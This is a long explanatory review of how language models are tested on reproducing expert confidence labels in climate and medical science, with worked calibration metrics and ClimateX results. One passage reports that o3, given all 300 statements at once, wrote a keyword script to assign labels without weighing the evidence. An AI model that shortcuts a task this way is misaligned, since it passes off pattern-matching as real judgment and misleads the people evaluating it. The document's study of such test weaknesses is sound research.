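Contamination is the hardest problem to rule out. The IPCC prints its labels beside its statements, and IARC publishes its groups in a table, so a model may have seen the question and answer together in training. Lacombe and colleagues found a sign of this in 2023. GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data ended in September 2021, after the IPCC released its volume on physical science but before it released the other two. When the experts' confidence rose by one level, the model's average answer rose by 0.44 of a level on the earlier volume and by 0.19 on the later ones. This suggests that the model recalled some labels from training, although the volumes cover different subjects and the model may have read more climate physics. The check no longer works for newer models, because their training data extend past the release of all three volumes.

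Lu tried to detect memorization by withholding the evidence and giving models only the conclusion, its location in the report and the definitions of the levels. Accuracy fell from 66% to 57% for DeepSeek-R1, from 65% to 58% for OpenAI's o3-mini and from 58% to 41% for GPT-4o. Lu concludes that models mainly evaluate the evidence, but concedes that memorization remains possible. The drop shows that the evidence helps, but not where the remaining accuracy comes from, and naming the section of the report may itself help a model recall the label.

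Web search can also contaminate a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ClimateX rose from 48.7% to 89.3% with search turned on. Lacombe and colleagues attribute the gain to access to relevant evidence, but a simpler explanation is that searching for an IPCC sentence can return the IPCC report, which includes the label. To test which explanation is right, researchers would have to block the reports and every copy of the dataset from the search results.

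The second hazard is wording that reveals the label. When Lacombe and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 all 300 ClimateX statements at once, it eventually wrote a short script that assigned labels by keyword: high for "very likely", medium for "suggest", low for "unlikely". Using keywords alone, the script was right 40.7% of the time, above the 33% baseline. A small language model they trained on the other ClimateX statements reached 53.7%, higher than any general model scored without search. The small model may have learned something about climate evidence, or just how IPCC authors phrase things.

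The clinical corpus has the same weakness. A classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in a claim separated the grades better than classifiers trained on models' activations, scoring 78.9 against their median of 71.8 on a measure where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Reading hedges is a legitimate skill that people also rely on, but a test that rewards it can't show whether a model can distinguish well-supported claims from weakly supported ones when the user's question contains no hedges.

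Labels also go out of date. This matters most in tests that don't give the model the evidence behind the label, because the model may know about newer research. Supplying the evidence largely avoids this problem. If a review of three trials found no difference, "no difference" remains the right answer for those three trials, even if later trials find one.

Finally, the human baselines are weak, so doing "better than humans" shows little here. Lacombe and colleagues asked three college-educated volunteers without scientific training to label the ClimateX test statements. They got 36.2% right, barely above the 33% baseline, and hardly distinguished low from medium confidence, with average answers of 1.46 for low statements and 1.50 for medium ones on a scale of 0 to 3. The volunteers labelled the statements while the test set was still being finalised, which Lacombe and colleagues later listed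 as a possible source of bias. Nobody has measured how well climate scientists would do, and some might do poorly outside their own specialty.

### Building a test for a new field

A team testing models on vaccine safety or nutrition could avoid most of these problems, though it would take some extra time. An example from Polzak and colleagues, a Cochrane review of oral cholera vaccines, shows what the work would involve.

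1. Choose labels that rate certainty and nothing else. GRADE ratings qualify, but the USPSTF's letters do not. The team should keep each body's original label, even if it later converts the labels to a shared scale.

2. Write each item as a complete claim, with the population, comparison, outcome and period. The cholera review has high certainty that two doses of the vaccine Shanchol reduce cases after one year, moderate certainty after two years and high certainty after five. Without the period, these become the same claim with conflicting labels. The abstract's sentence on side effects has no rating at all, so a vaccine safety team would have to find one in the body of the review or leave the claim out.

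3. Remove clues as well as labels. This means deleting any other ratings in the text and rewriting every claim in one plain style, so that "may reduce" and "reduces" don't reveal the grade. The team should then train a simple word-based classifier on the result. If it still predicts the grades well, the claims need more work.

4. Have people check every test item against its source. Polzak and colleagues' 20 minutes per question comes to about 100 hours for 300 items, which is affordable for most research groups.

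5. Record the date of each label and the version of the rules behind it. Claims graded after a model's training data end are the best protection against contamination, so the team should add new ones regularly. It should also keep related claims together when it divides the set, so that a model can't train on one result of a review and face another in the test.

6. Run the same items with and without the evidence, and with search both off and on. In the search condition, the team should block pages that contain the labels.

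7. Plan the mix of grades in advance. Long-term nutrition research relies heavily on observational studies, so a natural sample would contain few high GRADE ratings. The team could over-sample the rarer grades to get at least 100 claims at each level, and report the natural mix alongside.

8. Ask a second group of specialists to grade a sample without seeing the official labels. Their agreement with the first panel gives a realistic target for a model, which none of the five datasets has.

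9. Settle the rights before collecting anything. Tayebi Arasteh could release only code, because many of the claims derive from copyrighted abstracts. Lacombe and colleagues published ClimateX under a licence that allows anyone to reuse it with credit, but this also put the test answers online, where later models may have trained on them. A sensible compromise is to publish most of the set and keep some test items private.

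## How is calibration measured, and can scores be compared across domains?

Researchers usually measure correctness calibration with expected calibration error (ECE), the Brier score and AUROC. To measure agreement with expert confidence, they usually use accuracy, Cohen's kappa, slope and bias. Nearly all of these scores depend partly on the test, so a model can score better on climate questions than on cancer questions without being better calibrated on climate.

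### ECE, Brier score and AUROC

ECE condenses the comparison of confidence and accuracy in bins into one number. It averages the gap between each bin's average confidence, conf(B_m), and its accuracy, acc(B_m), weighted by the bin's share of all N answers, |B_m| / N:

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / N) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|, summed over the M bins.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence in each answer, p_i, and the outcome, y_i, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't:

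Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)².

Lower is better for both. AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer got higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 1 means confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get six right. Model A reports 0.9 confidence in five answers, four of which are right, and 0.6 in the other five, two of which are right. Model B reports 0.6 confidence in all ten.

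- **ECE.** Model A gets 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15. Model B has only one bin in use, with a gap of zero.
- **Brier score.** Model A gets (4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.225. Model B gets (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24.
- **AUROC.** Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. In Model A the right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs and equal confidence in 10, so AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71. In Model B every pair is a tie, so it is 0.5.

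Model B has the same limitation as the model that always reports 0.7. Its ECE is perfect, but a user can't use its confidence scores to select answers that are more than 60% accurate. A user who accepted only the answers to which Model A gave 0.9 confidence would be right 80% of the time.

The Brier score slightly favours Model A because it combines calibration with the ability to separate answers. It splits into three parts:

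Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each confidence level differs from overall accuracy, so higher is better. Uncertainty is overall accuracy multiplied by the error rate, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and depends only on the share of answers that are right. For Model A, the sum is 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225. For Model B, reliability and resolution are both zero.

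Real models show the same conflict between scores. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared several confidence signals from small Qwen2.5 models on the same 842 test questions. Verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.037, much better than the 0.070 for agreement among ten sampled answers. But sampling agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171), so choosing between the two on ECE alone would have favored the less useful signal. Once recalibrated, verbalized confidence mostly stayed close to 28%, the share of questions the models answered correctly.

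Models can also rank hypotheses fairly well but state poorly calibrated probabilities. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models the results of related experiments and asked for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true. Half of the hypotheses were true, so a constant answer of 50% would get a Brier score of 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol had AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.74, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than 0.25, mainly because their stated probabilities were too low. Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking, because a developer with enough labelled examples can rescale the probabilities, but rescaling that keeps their order can't improve the ranking.

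ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, therefore also subtract accuracy from average confidence. Across 11 models, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, an overconfidence of 9 percentage points.

### How bins and sample size affect ECE

Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. Suppose a model reports 0.62 for half its answers and gets 72% of them right, and reports 0.68 for the other half and gets 58% right. With ten equal bins, all the answers fall between 0.6 and 0.7, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.65, so ECE is zero. With 20 bins, the two halves fall into different bins and ECE is 0.10.

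In practice the choice of bins usually has a smaller effect, but it can still decide a close comparison. Ghosh and colleagues also tested a classifier that read confidence from the models' internal activations. Its ECE was clearly worse than that of verbalized confidence with 15 bins (0.050 against 0.037), but almost the same with ten (0.034 against 0.033). *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports a case in which the ranking did not depend on the binning rule. Five rules gave the same confidences ECEs from 0.133 to 0.156, but two recalibrated versions scored better under every rule, and always in the same order.

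Verbalized confidence is especially hard to bin because models use so few numbers. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of exactly 100 in 68% of cases, and was right in 79% of those. When ratings are this concentrated, most bins are nearly empty and their measured accuracy is mostly noise. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids sparse bins by putting an equal number of answers in each. That works well when confidence ratings are spread smoothly, but it can't meaningfully divide hundreds of answers that are all rated 100.

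Small samples also inflate ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model answers 300 questions, spread evenly over ten bins, its ECE will typically be about 0.06 instead of zero. In a bin of 30 answers with a true accuracy of 70%, observed accuracy will miss that figure by about 7 percentage points on average through chance alone, and because ECE uses absolute gaps, errors in different bins don't cancel. With 3,000 questions, the ECE would be about 0.02. The same model will therefore tend to look worse calibrated in a domain with 300 test questions than in one with 3,000.

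### Slope and bias

Accuracy, the share of claims for which the model picks the experts' label, is the simplest measure of agreement with expert confidence. It treats all errors alike, so calling a low-confidence claim "medium" counts the same as calling it "very high". In ClimateX, Lacombe and colleagues therefore also average the model's answers at each expert level, on their 0 to 3 scale, and fit a line through the four averages. The slope shows how well the model distinguishes the levels, and the bias is the mean of the four averages minus 1.5, the mean expert level.

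The table compares the averages for GPT-4, given one example of each confidence level, with those for a model that picks "medium" or "high" with equal probability regardless of the statement.

| Expert level | GPT-4's average | Error | Coin-toss average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0) | 1.06 | +1.06 | 1.50 | +1.50 |
| Medium (1) | 1.41 | +0.41 | 1.50 | +0.50 |
| High (2) | 1.88 | −0.12 | 1.50 | −0.50 |
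| Very high (3) | 1.98 | −1.02 | 1.50 | −1.50 |

To get the slope, multiply each average by its level's distance from 1.5, add up the results, and divide by the sum of the squared distances:

slope = (−1.5 × 1.06 − 0.5 × 1.41 + 0.5 × 1.88 + 1.5 × 1.98) / 5 = 1.615 / 5 = 0.323.

The bias is the average of the four errors:

bias = (1.06 + 0.41 − 0.12 − 1.02) / 4 = +0.083.

This bias weights the four levels equally, although the test has twice as many medium and high statements as low and very high ones. Weighting each statement equally gives a bias of +0.10.

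GPT-4 rated low-confidence claims a full level too high and very-high-confidence claims almost a full level too low. These errors nearly cancel, so its bias is just +0.083. Bias can therefore only show whether a model's answers are too high or too low overall.

The coin-toss model produces the same pattern in a stronger form, with a bias of zero and a slope of zero. It isn't overconfident in any useful sense, since it knows nothing about the claims. Any model that can't tell the levels apart and stays near the middle of the scale will overstate the weakest claims and understate the strongest. For GPT-4 we can separate the two effects, because the fitted line puts the error at level x at

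bias + (1 − slope) × (1.5 − x).

For low-confidence claims, this gives 0.083 + 0.677 × 1.5, or about 1.10, close to the actual 1.06. The flat slope accounts for 1.02 of the 1.10, and a general tendency to answer too high accounts for the other 0.08.

GPT-4's main problem on this test was poor discrimination. Its ratings differed too little between claims, so it rated weak claims too high and strong claims too low. Lacombe and colleagues describe its errors on low- and medium-confidence claims as overconfidence, which matches what a user asking about those claims would experience but is misleading as an explanation. Making GPT-4 more cautious across the board would have improved its answers on weak claims but made those on strong claims even worse. Cohere's Command-XL, by contrast, had a bias of +0.68 and overstated even the high-confidence claims, which poor discrimination alone can't explain.

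### Cohen's kappa and the 25% assumption

Two raters who guess will sometimes agree by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. In Cohen's version, p_e depends on how often each rater uses each label. If experts label a third of the claims "medium" and the model labels half of them "medium", they will agree on that label by chance for a sixth of the claims. Adding up such products for all the labels gives p_e.

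In their 2025 study, Lacombe and colleagues report what they call Cohen's kappa, but they fix p_e at 25% because there are four levels. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an accuracy of 48.7%, this gives

(0.487 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.316.

Every kappa in their results is accuracy minus 0.25, divided by 0.75, so it ranks the models exactly as accuracy does and adds no information. This fixed-chance formula is a legitimate statistic, but it has other names. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, lists it as Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S.

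The actual label frequencies make a noticeable difference. The precision and recall figures published for GPT-4 in 2023 are detailed enough to reconstruct how often it gave each answer on the 300 test statements: 6 low, 131 medium, 139 high and 24 very high. The experts' counts were 50, 100, 100 and 50. Chance agreement is then

p_e = (50 × 6 + 100 × 131 + 100 × 139 + 50 × 24) / 300² = 0.317.

GPT-4's accuracy of 47% gives a kappa of (0.47 − 0.317) / 0.683 = 0.22, compared with 0.29 under the 25% assumption. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Nominal Scales* (2012) notes that a uniform assumption may underestimate chance agreement when raters hardly ever use some categories, and GPT-4 answered "low" for only 2% of the statements.

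The flaw is clearer with a model that has no skill. A model that always answers "medium" is right on a third of the ClimateX test statements. The fixed-chance formula gives it 0.11, while Cohen's kappa gives it 0. On the IARC set, a model that always answered "not classifiable" would be right about 47% of the time. With four groups, the formula would give it 0.29, the same as GPT-4's score on ClimateX.

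Cohen's kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one label dominates, because chance agreement is then high too. *Measuring Agreement Using Guessing Models and Knowledge Coefficients* recommends reporting Cohen's kappa together with the fixed-chance version, since either can be closer to the truth depending on how the labels are actually distributed. Reporting both seems sensible, provided each is named correctly.

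Neither version gives credit for near misses, so ordered labels call for weighted kappa. It compares the average disagreement between the raters with the disagreement expected by chance:

κ_w = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement) / (expected weighted disagreement).

Linear weights count an error of two levels as twice as bad as an error of one, and quadratic weights count it as four times as bad. GPT-4's mean squared error on ClimateX was 0.75, compared with 1.37 expected by chance, so its quadratic weighted kappa is 1 − 0.75 / 1.37 = 0.45. This is double its unweighted kappa because at least 137 of its 159 wrong answers were only one level off.

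A kappa therefore means little unless the researchers state the weights. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2024) gives the example of two experts who sorted 33 recordings of fetal heart rate into normal, suspicious and pathological. Their kappa was 0.55 without weights, 0.66 with linear weights and 0.77 with quadratic weights. The paper also notes that the distance between ordered categories is arbitrary. This affects slope and bias too, because nobody has shown that the step from low to medium confidence is as large as the step from high to very high.

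### What blocks a comparison between domains

The mix of labels affects most of these scores. GPT-4 picked the right label for 10% of the low statements, 61% of the medium, 66% of the high and 18% of the very high, which gives an overall accuracy of 47% on the test's actual mix. The same accuracy at each level would give 39% if the test had equal numbers of statements at each level, and 63.5% if it had only medium and high statements in equal numbers. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, shows that macro recall, the unweighted average of the accuracies at each level, doesn't change with the mix. A model that guesses gets a macro recall of 1 divided by the number of levels.

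Bias can also change with the mix of expert confidence levels in a dataset. Averaged over claims, the coin-toss model has a bias of zero on ClimateX, where the mean expert level is 1.5. On the IARC set, the mean is only about 0.9 if "not classifiable" counts as 0, so the same model would have a bias of about +0.6. It would look seriously overconfident about cancer but not about climate, although it behaves identically in both.

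Percentages are hard to compare across domains when their base is unclear. Lacombe and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Flash became up to 21.3% overconfident on climate and 35.6% on cancer hazards, but don't say what these are percentages of. If the base is the mean expert level, both figures come to about 0.3 of a level. If it is the full 3-point scale, they come to 0.6 of a level for climate and 1.1 levels for cancer hazards.

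Accuracy also depends on the number of confidence levels. A random guess is right 25% of the time with four levels and 33% with three, and merging two neighbouring levels turns some errors into correct answers. Lu's climate dataset has three levels and ClimateX has four, so accuracies on the two aren't comparable, even though both datasets come from the same IPCC assessment.

Difficulty mainly affects correctness calibration. Michael and colleagues isolated its effect with LifeEval, which gives a model a person's sex and an age they have already reached, then asks it to guess their age at death and the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They compared that probability with official US life tables. Average confidence was 34% for the 1-year range, where the true probability was 10%, and 81% for the 20-year range, where it was 92%. The same models were therefore overconfident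 on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones about the same subject. Michael and colleagues suggest that, as in people, confidence is a noisy signal that responds too little to difficulty, much as a flat slope leads GPT-4 to overstate weak claims. So if models are more overconfident about toxicology than about trivia, that may only be because toxicology is harder.

Difficulty also changes what counts as a good Brier score. A constant forecast equal to the model's accuracy scores 0.09 when accuracy is 90% and 0.25 when it is 50%. A score of 0.12 is therefore poor in the first case and very good in the second. At very low accuracy, ECE and the Brier score can rank results differently. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), Llama 3 had its worst ECE in Chinese, but its Brier score in Chinese was the second best among the non-English languages. The study advises against interpreting calibration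 scores where accuracy is no better than chance.

The hardest obstacle to comparing scores across domains is that the labels mean different things, which no formula can fix. An error of one level on the IPCC scale means the model misjudged how well supported a finding is, while on the IARC scale it may only reflect the decision to score Group 3 as 0. The same average bias in two domains, say +0.3, can therefore reflect different mistakes.

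### What a fair comparison would report

Igoe and colleagues come closest to a fair design for comparing correctness calibration across domains. They gave models the same kind of task in three areas of biology: how drugs change gene activity, which genes cancer cells depend on, and which genetic variants are linked to human traits. Each area had 2,000 test cases, half of them true. They reported Brier scores, AUROC and a calibration error that needs no bins, with 95% intervals. Balancing the labels removes differences in the proportion of true cases, but not differences in difficulty, and a model calibrated for a 50:50 mix may be badly miscalibrated where true hypotheses are rare. A comparison should therefore also report accuracy in each domain and how far the Brier score improves on a constant forecast.

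The most useful result to publish on agreement with expert confidence is the full table of expert labels against model labels in each domain. For a four-level scale, this table has only 16 numbers, from which readers can calculate accuracy, macro recall, slope, bias and any version of kappa. Researchers should also report confidence intervals and the scores of a constant answer and of random guessing near the middle of the scale. With 300 statements and an accuracy near 47%, the 95% margin of error is almost 6 percentage points either way, so small gaps between models are weak evidence of which is better.

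When the scales differ in meaning, comparing the order of ratings is safer than comparing the distances between them. Researchers can measure how often a model ranks two claims in the same order as the experts, which doesn't require equal steps between levels. James notes that rank correlations work this way but miss a constant offset between two raters, so they would have to be reported alongside bias rather than replace it.

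Changes within a domain are also easier to compare across domains than raw scores are. If researchers test one model on the same claims with two thinking budgets, the labels and difficulty stay fixed, and only the amount of reasoning changes. They can then check whether the slope falls or the bias rises in both climate and cancer, even though a bias of +0.3 means something different in each.

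## How well do models reproduce expert confidence in climate science?

The best general-purpose models choose the same confidence label as IPCC authors for about half of climate statements, and that share has barely risen since 2023. Web search raised it to almost 90%, but the models may have found the IPCC's labels online. When Lu gave models the evidence for a finding without its label, they improved much less.

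### ClimateX scores since 2023

Lacombe and colleagues ran the first ClimateX tests in June 2023 on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Command-XL. GPT-4 did best, picking the right label for 44.3% of the 300 test statements when it saw only the statement and 47.0% when the prompt also included one labelled example of each confidence level. The examples raised the slope of all three models, meaning the models separated the levels better, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 43.4% to 41.7%.

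The three non-expert volunteers, who scored 36.2%, could tell the upper two confidence levels from the lower two but could not distinguish the levels within each pair. Their average answer was 1.89 for high-confidence statements and 1.88 for very-high-confidence ones, compared with about 1.5 for the other two levels. This gives a slope of about 0.17, roughly half of GPT-4's 0.32.

Lacombe and colleagues tested newer models in 2025. Among general models without search, Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 48.7%, and GPT-4o scored 44.0%. The study reports a marked improvement since early 2023, measured against GPT-3.5 Turbo's 39.7%. Compared with GPT-4's 47.0% in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Pro got only five more statements right out of 300, which could easily be chance. GPT-4 scored 42.4% in the 2025 study, so a change of set-up lowered its score by more than the difference between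 the best models of the two years.

The set-up can affect bias even more than accuracy. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received all 300 statements in a single prompt, its accuracy fell only to 45.3%, but its bias rose from +0.07 to +0.35. Lacombe and colleagues report that rewording the prompt made little difference, so the number of statements a model labels at once may matter more than the prompt's wording.

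*LLMs Performance Evaluation* (2025), a separate study from Stony Brook University and Brookhaven National Laboratory, tested four OpenAI models on ClimateX. GPT-4.5-preview outperformed the older models, and the highest accuracy was 51.3%.

| System | Year of study | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 2025 | 89.3% |
| RoBERTa, trained on ClimateX statements | 2025 | 53.7% |
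| Best of four OpenAI models | 2025 | 51.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 48.7% |
| GPT-4 with four examples | 2023 | 47.0% |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 44.0% |
| Keyword script written by o3 | 2025 | 40.7% |
| Three non-experts | 2023 | 36.2% |
| Always answering "medium" | n/a | 33.3% |

Accuracy alone does not show some differences between models. Among models without search, Lacombe and colleagues report slopes from 0.049 for Google's small Gemma 7B to 0.360 for Mistral's open model Mixtral 8x22B. Mixtral was slightly better at separating the levels than GPT-4 had been in 2023, but it picked the right label only 38.1% of the time because it rated statements 0.42 of a level too high on average. A developer could partly correct this by lowering its ratings. Gemma 2B had almost no bias (+0.01), but its accuracy of 33.9% was about what a model would get by always giving the same answer.

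There appears to be no published ClimateX score for any model released in 2026, so these figures describe models well behind the current best. The nearest evidence on newer models comes from biology, where Igoe and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol stated poorly calibrated probabilities even when given relevant experimental results.

A newer climate test also covers mostly older models. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 fairly small open models on 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, a report required by Congress that also labels its findings from low to very high confidence. Given only the claim, Mistral-7B picked the right label 52.9% of the time, Qwen2.5-7B 50.5% and Llama-3.1-8B 31.8%. The first two scores are higher than most on ClimateX, but 53.9% of the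 labels are "high", so always answering "high" would beat all three models. Gemma-3-270M, the smallest model tested, scored 54.2%, just two claims more than that constant answer, so it probably said "high" almost every time.

### Nonsense, falsehoods and satire

To check that the models weren't answering at random, Lacombe and colleagues also tested the 2023 models on 337 sentences from outside climate science. The set contained 100 true factual statements, 100 false ones, 100 grammatical but nonsensical sentences, and 37 sentences from the satirical newspaper The Onion. The prompt was almost the same as the ClimateX prompt but didn't mention climate, and the models could again answer "I don't know".

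On the 0 to 3 scale, GPT-4 gave the false statements an average of 0.3 and the true ones 1.9. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 0.7 and 1.8. GPT-3.5 Turbo declined to label 57% of the nonsense sentences and GPT-4 declined 25%, while Command-XL labelled all of them and was very overconfident about false, satirical and nonsense sentences. The satirical sentences are the weakest part of the check because some of them may be true and nobody had established the right answers.

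These results rule out random answering by the two GPT models, but they are less informative about whether the models can judge the strength of evidence. GPT-4 rated true statements 1.6 levels above false ones, but rated very-high-confidence IPCC statements only 0.9 levels above low-confidence ones. Low-confidence findings are usually plausible and may well turn out to be true, so they are harder to recognise than false statements. GPT-4 also gave a confidence label to three-quarters of the nonsense sentences, which suggests that it often guesses instead of declining to answer.

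On the climate statements, the models declined at most 4% of the time. Lacombe and colleagues caution that the prompt may have made declining less likely, since it began by telling each model it was a knowledgeable climate science assistant. They repeated some of these checks in 2025 and report the same general pattern, but don't give figures for each model.

### Did the models remember the labels?

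In 2023, both GPT models separated the confidence levels about twice as well in the IPCC's physical science volume, published before GPT-3.5 Turbo's training cutoff, as in the two later volumes. Lacombe and colleagues write that this difference strongly suggests recall, but that the volumes' different topics could also explain it.

The averages at each level fit the difference in topics better than they fit memory. These are GPT-3.5 Turbo's when it saw four examples:

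| Expert level | Physical science volume | Later volumes |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0) | 1.21 | 1.07 |
| Medium (1) | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| High (2) | 1.83 | 1.55 |
| Very high (3) | 2.50 | 1.58 |

If the model had remembered the labels, it should have rated the low-confidence statements in the physical science volume lower than those in the later volumes. It rated them slightly higher, as it did at every other level. The difference in slope comes entirely from the very-high-confidence statements, and the test set has only ten of these from the physical science volume. If their average rating had been 1.58, as in the later volumes, the slope on the physical science volume would have been 0.16, slightly below the 0.19 for the others. The same calculation removes the difference for GPT-4, with or without examples.

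One of the ten statements is that carbon dioxide has risen by 47% and methane by 156% since 1750, far more than they changed between ice ages and warm periods over at least the past 800,000 years. A model could assign that statement very high confidence based on general climate information in its training text, without recalling the IPCC's label. Ten statements are too few to establish whether the models recalled the labels.

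Later models are more likely to have memorized the labels, since they could have trained on all three volumes and on ClimateX itself. If Gemini 2.5 Pro did learn the labels, it retained surprisingly few, since it still misclassified more than half the statements. The IPCC's next assessment will allow a cleaner test of models trained before its publication.

### How much of the label is in the wording?

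The keyword script that o3 wrote used no knowledge of climate science, but it beat seven of the 11 non-reasoning models in the 2025 study, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. The script scored 7 percentage points higher than always answering "medium", and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 15 points higher than that baseline. If Gemini relied on the same cues as the script, they could account for almost half of its 15-point advantage.

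The IPCC's rules limit when authors may give a likelihood, so a statement that something is "very likely" is probably a high-confidence statement, whatever the subject. A model that has learned this convention can use the wording as a cue and score well without weighing any evidence.

The dataset's designers removed some of the linguistic clues that models could use to guess the answers. According to *IPCC Confidence in Climate Statements*, the dataset's description on Hugging Face, they deleted opening words such as "However" and "In summary" from 29 of the test statements so that these wouldn't bias the answers. They also split 19 statements that contained conflicting labels and removed six leftover labels from the middle of others. But they couldn't delete likelihood terms and hedges without changing what the statements claim. According to the description, models may be picking up on linguistic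 cues.

The small trained model, RoBERTa, got 15 more statements right than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It has only 355 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards, so it is unlikely to have stored more climate science than Gemini. One of its other advantages was that Lacombe and colleagues matched the mix of labels in its training data to the test set, so it could learn how often each label would appear. The general models had to estimate this, which GPT-4 did badly in 2023, when it hardly ever answered "low".

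RoBERTa's training data may also include near-copies of some test statements, because the designers drew the test statements at random from the same IPCC reports, which often repeat findings. One sentence about the resolution of climate models appears twice in the training data, word for word and with the same label. A simple check would be to run the trained model on the US assessment's claims. If it did no better there than a constant answer, most of what it learned was probably specific to the IPCC's reports and phrasing.

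### What did the models find when they searched?

The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 45.0% accuracy at its best thinking budget without web search. Adding search raised its accuracy to 88.3%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues attribute the gains to better access to evidence and recommend investing in retrieval ahead of longer reasoning. *Think with Moderation*, a companion version of the study, describes the task as essentially solved when models can use search.

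But the searches could just as well have returned the labels. The IPCC publishes the summary of its physical science volume as a web page that includes the confidence levels of findings, and a search for the wording of a ClimateX statement can bring up that page. The 2023 prompt also identified each statement as coming from one of the three IPCC volumes. If the 2025 prompt did the same, a model with a search tool could have searched for those volumes directly.

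The study didn't rule out this explanation. Lacombe and colleagues don't describe any steps to keep IPCC pages or copies of the dataset out of the search results, or report which pages the models used. They criticise other benchmarks that allow search for not controlling what it retrieves, but the same criticism applies to their own result.

The high scores and the small gap between the two Gemini models also point towards label retrieval. Trained GRADE raters who looked at the same medical evidence fell well short of perfect agreement, so a model that judged the evidence for itself would probably disagree with the IPCC on more than one statement in ten. The two Gemini models finished only three statements apart, as they might if both were copying labels from web pages, which takes little skill and would bring a weaker model up to the level of a stronger one. The small gap is weak evidence,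 however, because the two models were only 11 statements apart without search.

If researchers kept records of the pages each model opened, they could, without running a new experiment, compare its accuracy on statements where it reached an IPCC page with its accuracy on the rest. They could also compare accuracy on test statements that the designers had edited with accuracy on those they had left alone. If the models were matching text, they should do worse on the edited statements.

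Search would be useful to the public even if every correct answer came from an IPCC page. When someone asks a chatbot how sure scientists are about a finding, an accurate report of the official assessment is a good answer. But a model that can only look up confidence labels can't help with a new study or a question that no panel has assessed.

### Evidence without the label

To test the ability that the search experiment was supposed to measure, Lu gave language models the IPCC authors' summary of the evidence and masked the confidence label on the conclusion. One summary, on sudden warmings of the upper atmosphere over the poles, included a finding that climate models reproduce one form of these events at about the right frequency on average, though individual models' biases vary widely. The language models had to rate how much confidence this mixed evidence justified.

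The evidence improved all three models' accuracy by 7 to 17 percentage points. Without it, GPT-4o scored well below the 55% that a model would get by always answering "high", while DeepSeek-R1 scored 57% and o3-mini 58%. These two reasoning models beat that baseline by only 2 or 3 points, which is within the margin of error of almost 4 points either way, though Lu describes their scores as substantially above the baseline.

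Accuracy alone slightly understates the models' performance. Macro-F1 gives each label equal weight and penalises both missed and mistaken uses of it. Always answering "high" gets a macro-F1 of 0.24, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.54 and o3-mini 0.60 without any evidence. Both models could therefore tell the levels apart to some extent, whether from memory, general knowledge or the wording. With the evidence, their scores rose to 0.65 and 0.63. Adding three worked examples raised o3-mini's score further, to 0.68, but slightly lowered the other two models' scores.

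The fairest way to compare these gains with those from search is by the share of a model's errors that each kind of help removed.

| Help given | Model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search (ClimateX) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% | 89.3% | 79% |
| Web search (ClimateX) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 88.3% | 79% |
| IPCC evidence summary (Lu) | DeepSeek-R1 | 57% | 66% | 21% |
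| IPCC evidence summary (Lu) | o3-mini | 58% | 65% | 17% |
| IPCC evidence summary (Lu) | GPT-4o | 41% | 58% | 29% |

Most of the gain from search probably came from finding the labels themselves, since the evidence a web search happens to find is unlikely to be so much more helpful than a summary by the people who chose the labels. Models also seem only moderately good at turning evidence into a confidence level, since even the best of the three got a third of the conclusions wrong when given the relevant evidence.

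The two tests aren't strictly comparable, because they differ in the number of confidence levels, the mix of labels and how their designers selected statements. The studies also have only one model in common, GPT-4o. Without evidence, it scored 44.0% on ClimateX, which is 11 points above that test's baseline, and 41% on Lu's conclusions, which is 14 points below the baseline for that test.

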